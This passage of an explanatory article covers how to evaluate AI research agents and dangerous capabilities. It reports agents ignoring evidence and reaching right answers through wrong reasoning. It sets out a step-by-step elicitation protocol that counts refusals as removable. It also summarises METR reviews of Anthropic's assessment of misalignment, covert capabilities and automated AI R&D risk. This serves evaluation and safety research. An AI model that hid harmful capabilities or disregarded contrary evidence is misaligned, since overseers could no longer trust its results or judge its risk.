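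Shares of variation also depend on what the researchers chose to vary, which here was three very different models and two similar scaffolds. Larger changes to a scaffold can have a very large effect, as Kimi K3's failure with ProteinMPNN in Claude Code showed.

### Deploying a research assistant

A laboratory that wants to deploy an agent should look mainly at its completion rate on tasks like the laboratory's own, with the tools it will have in deployment and an independent check that the results are right. If fallbacks are part of the product, the test should include them, but the laboratory also needs the trigger rate to know how often the results come from a fallback rather than from the agent itself.

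Evaluators should pair the completion rate with a test that uses planted faults. They could change the units in a data file, or make a simulator return the result for the wrong temperature, and count how often the agent reports a problem. In an unplanned case of this kind, Alfred and Sundararaghavan's agent read millimetres as micrometres and carried on.

Ríos-García and colleagues examined the agents' steps and found that in 68% of runs, the agent obtained a result but did not use it. The agent revised a belief after evidence against it in only 26% of runs. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* reports that this analysis covered 619 tasks and counted a run even if the agent ignored only one result. This makes the 68% hard to translate into a risk. The rate was highest, at 82%, in the routine workflows, where the agents generally did best, so many of the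 ignored results must have been harmless. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

Consistency matters too, because a laboratory can't always tell which of several attempts was right. In two of the harder fields, working out a molecule's structure from its spectra and identifying unknown ions, agents had less than a 5% chance of succeeding on every one of four to six attempts. N. M. Anoop Krishnan, one of the researchers, told Science News that agents are best suited to tasks "where we know exactly what we want".

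The unaided success rate matters for deployment when the assistant will have to work without a suitable tool. A group that develops new numerical methods should give it considerable weight, but one that runs the same kind of simulation every week can mostly ignore it.

### Claiming that a model understands a field

A claim about what a model understands needs the unaided success rate and a list of the permitted aids. A completion rate can't support such a claim, for the reasons that led Alfred and Sundararaghavan to remove their fallbacks. A low score with tools doesn't prove that a model lacks understanding. For example, someone who saw only GPT-4.1-mini's score of 76.6% with a calculator would underestimate its grasp of school maths.

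Knowing one equation or algorithm doesn't show that a model knows a field. An evaluator would have to test many results, including some unfamiliar cases, and should also test the choice of method. This would take the scientists' objection into account while keeping the test. A good question might describe a stiff problem without using the word "stiff" and let the model call any solver in SciPy. The library wouldn't be a fallback there, because the question tests which solver the model chooses.

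A correct answer is not enough to show that a model understands a result, even when the model produced the answer itself. *Position: Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes 28 attempts in which coding agents used the particle simulator Geant4 to try to rediscover a known quantity that physicists use to tell particles apart. In 8 of the 28 (4 of 20 with the main model and 4 of 8 with two others), the agent reached a result that looked right through wrong reasoning that failed when conditions changed. The samples are small, but the failure rate is too high to rely on final answers alone. An evaluator can rerun the task under changed conditions and score the explanation separately, as DiscoverPhysics does.

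### Judging whether a model is dangerous

Someone who asks whether a model could help an attacker break into a power grid needs to know the most the model can do, because an attacker can add any aid that helps. Evaluators call the search for this maximum elicitation. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists techniques such as better prompts, access to a command line or the internet, choosing the best of several answers, and putting the model in a scaffold that lets it refine its work. According to the institute, research suggests that such techniques can improve performance by as much as increasing training compute 5- to 20-fold would. The institute has also offered to license other people's scaffolds to test the full extent of models' capabilities.

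In outline, elicitation works like this:

1. Build the best agent available, with suitable tools and a way to handle long tasks.
2. Improve it on practice tasks, and keep the test tasks separate so that the agent isn't tuned to them.
3. Run the test tasks and read through the failures.
4. Repair failures that have an easy, general fix, such as a cut-off prompt, a formatting error or a refusal. Then rerun the task or count it as a success.
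5. Leave failures with no obvious fix, such as a misunderstood technical concept, as failures.
6. Allow a safety margin for better methods that someone else may find.

Some failures fall between steps 4 and 5. For example, an agent may check its work so carefully that it runs out of tokens, and telling it to hurry would help on this task but hurt on others. The evaluator should use the practice tasks to decide how to treat such cases before seeing the test results.

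Elicitation and no-fallback tests treat refusals differently. A no-fallback test counts a refusal as a failure because the model has not demonstrated any knowledge. When elicitation is used to test for danger, counting a refusal as a failure would be a mistake, because a little retraining can often remove the refusal.

A high no-fallback score on a dangerous task is alarming in itself, because the model needs no help. But a low score isn't evidence of safety if the model scores high with a simple scaffold. In the Brainfuck experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched Opus when given helper code, but written advice didn't help it. An evaluator who had tried only the advice would have missed most of what Sonnet could do.

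For elicitation, the evaluator should try several configurations, including plain reasoning, and use the highest score. Switching everything on doesn't always give the best result. In the maths experiment, the models did best with no tools.

An aid can raise a score without revealing a capability of the model. Ríos-García and colleagues gave agents the opening steps of an earlier successful run. In routine workflows such as building a machine-learning pipeline, one or two steps were enough to raise the success rate, which shows that a small hint can close the gap. In the harder fields, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution. The higher score there mostly reflects the aid, and an attacker who already had that much of the solution would have little need for the model.

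For the same reason, an evaluator should compare the elicited score with what people could do using the same aids without a model. This is another use for the fallback-only score. If a public program already does the dangerous part, a high score for the agent doesn't mean that the model adds much danger.

Judgments about current models depend on these measurements. In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the danger from misalignment, the possibility that its models might pursue aims their developers didn't intend (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because they trusted the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report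 "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not test the models' capabilities themselves.

An argument of this kind depends on how well the evaluators elicited the models' capabilities. If they missed a scaffold that makes the models much more capable, the main reason for thinking the risk is low no longer holds. The first claim about misalignment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (roughly, the ability to do harm unnoticed), and the first limitation the report lists is that these capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes.

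Limited capabilities also provide only temporary reassurance. In November, with access to extensive non-public data, METR examined a different danger, AI systems automating AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.
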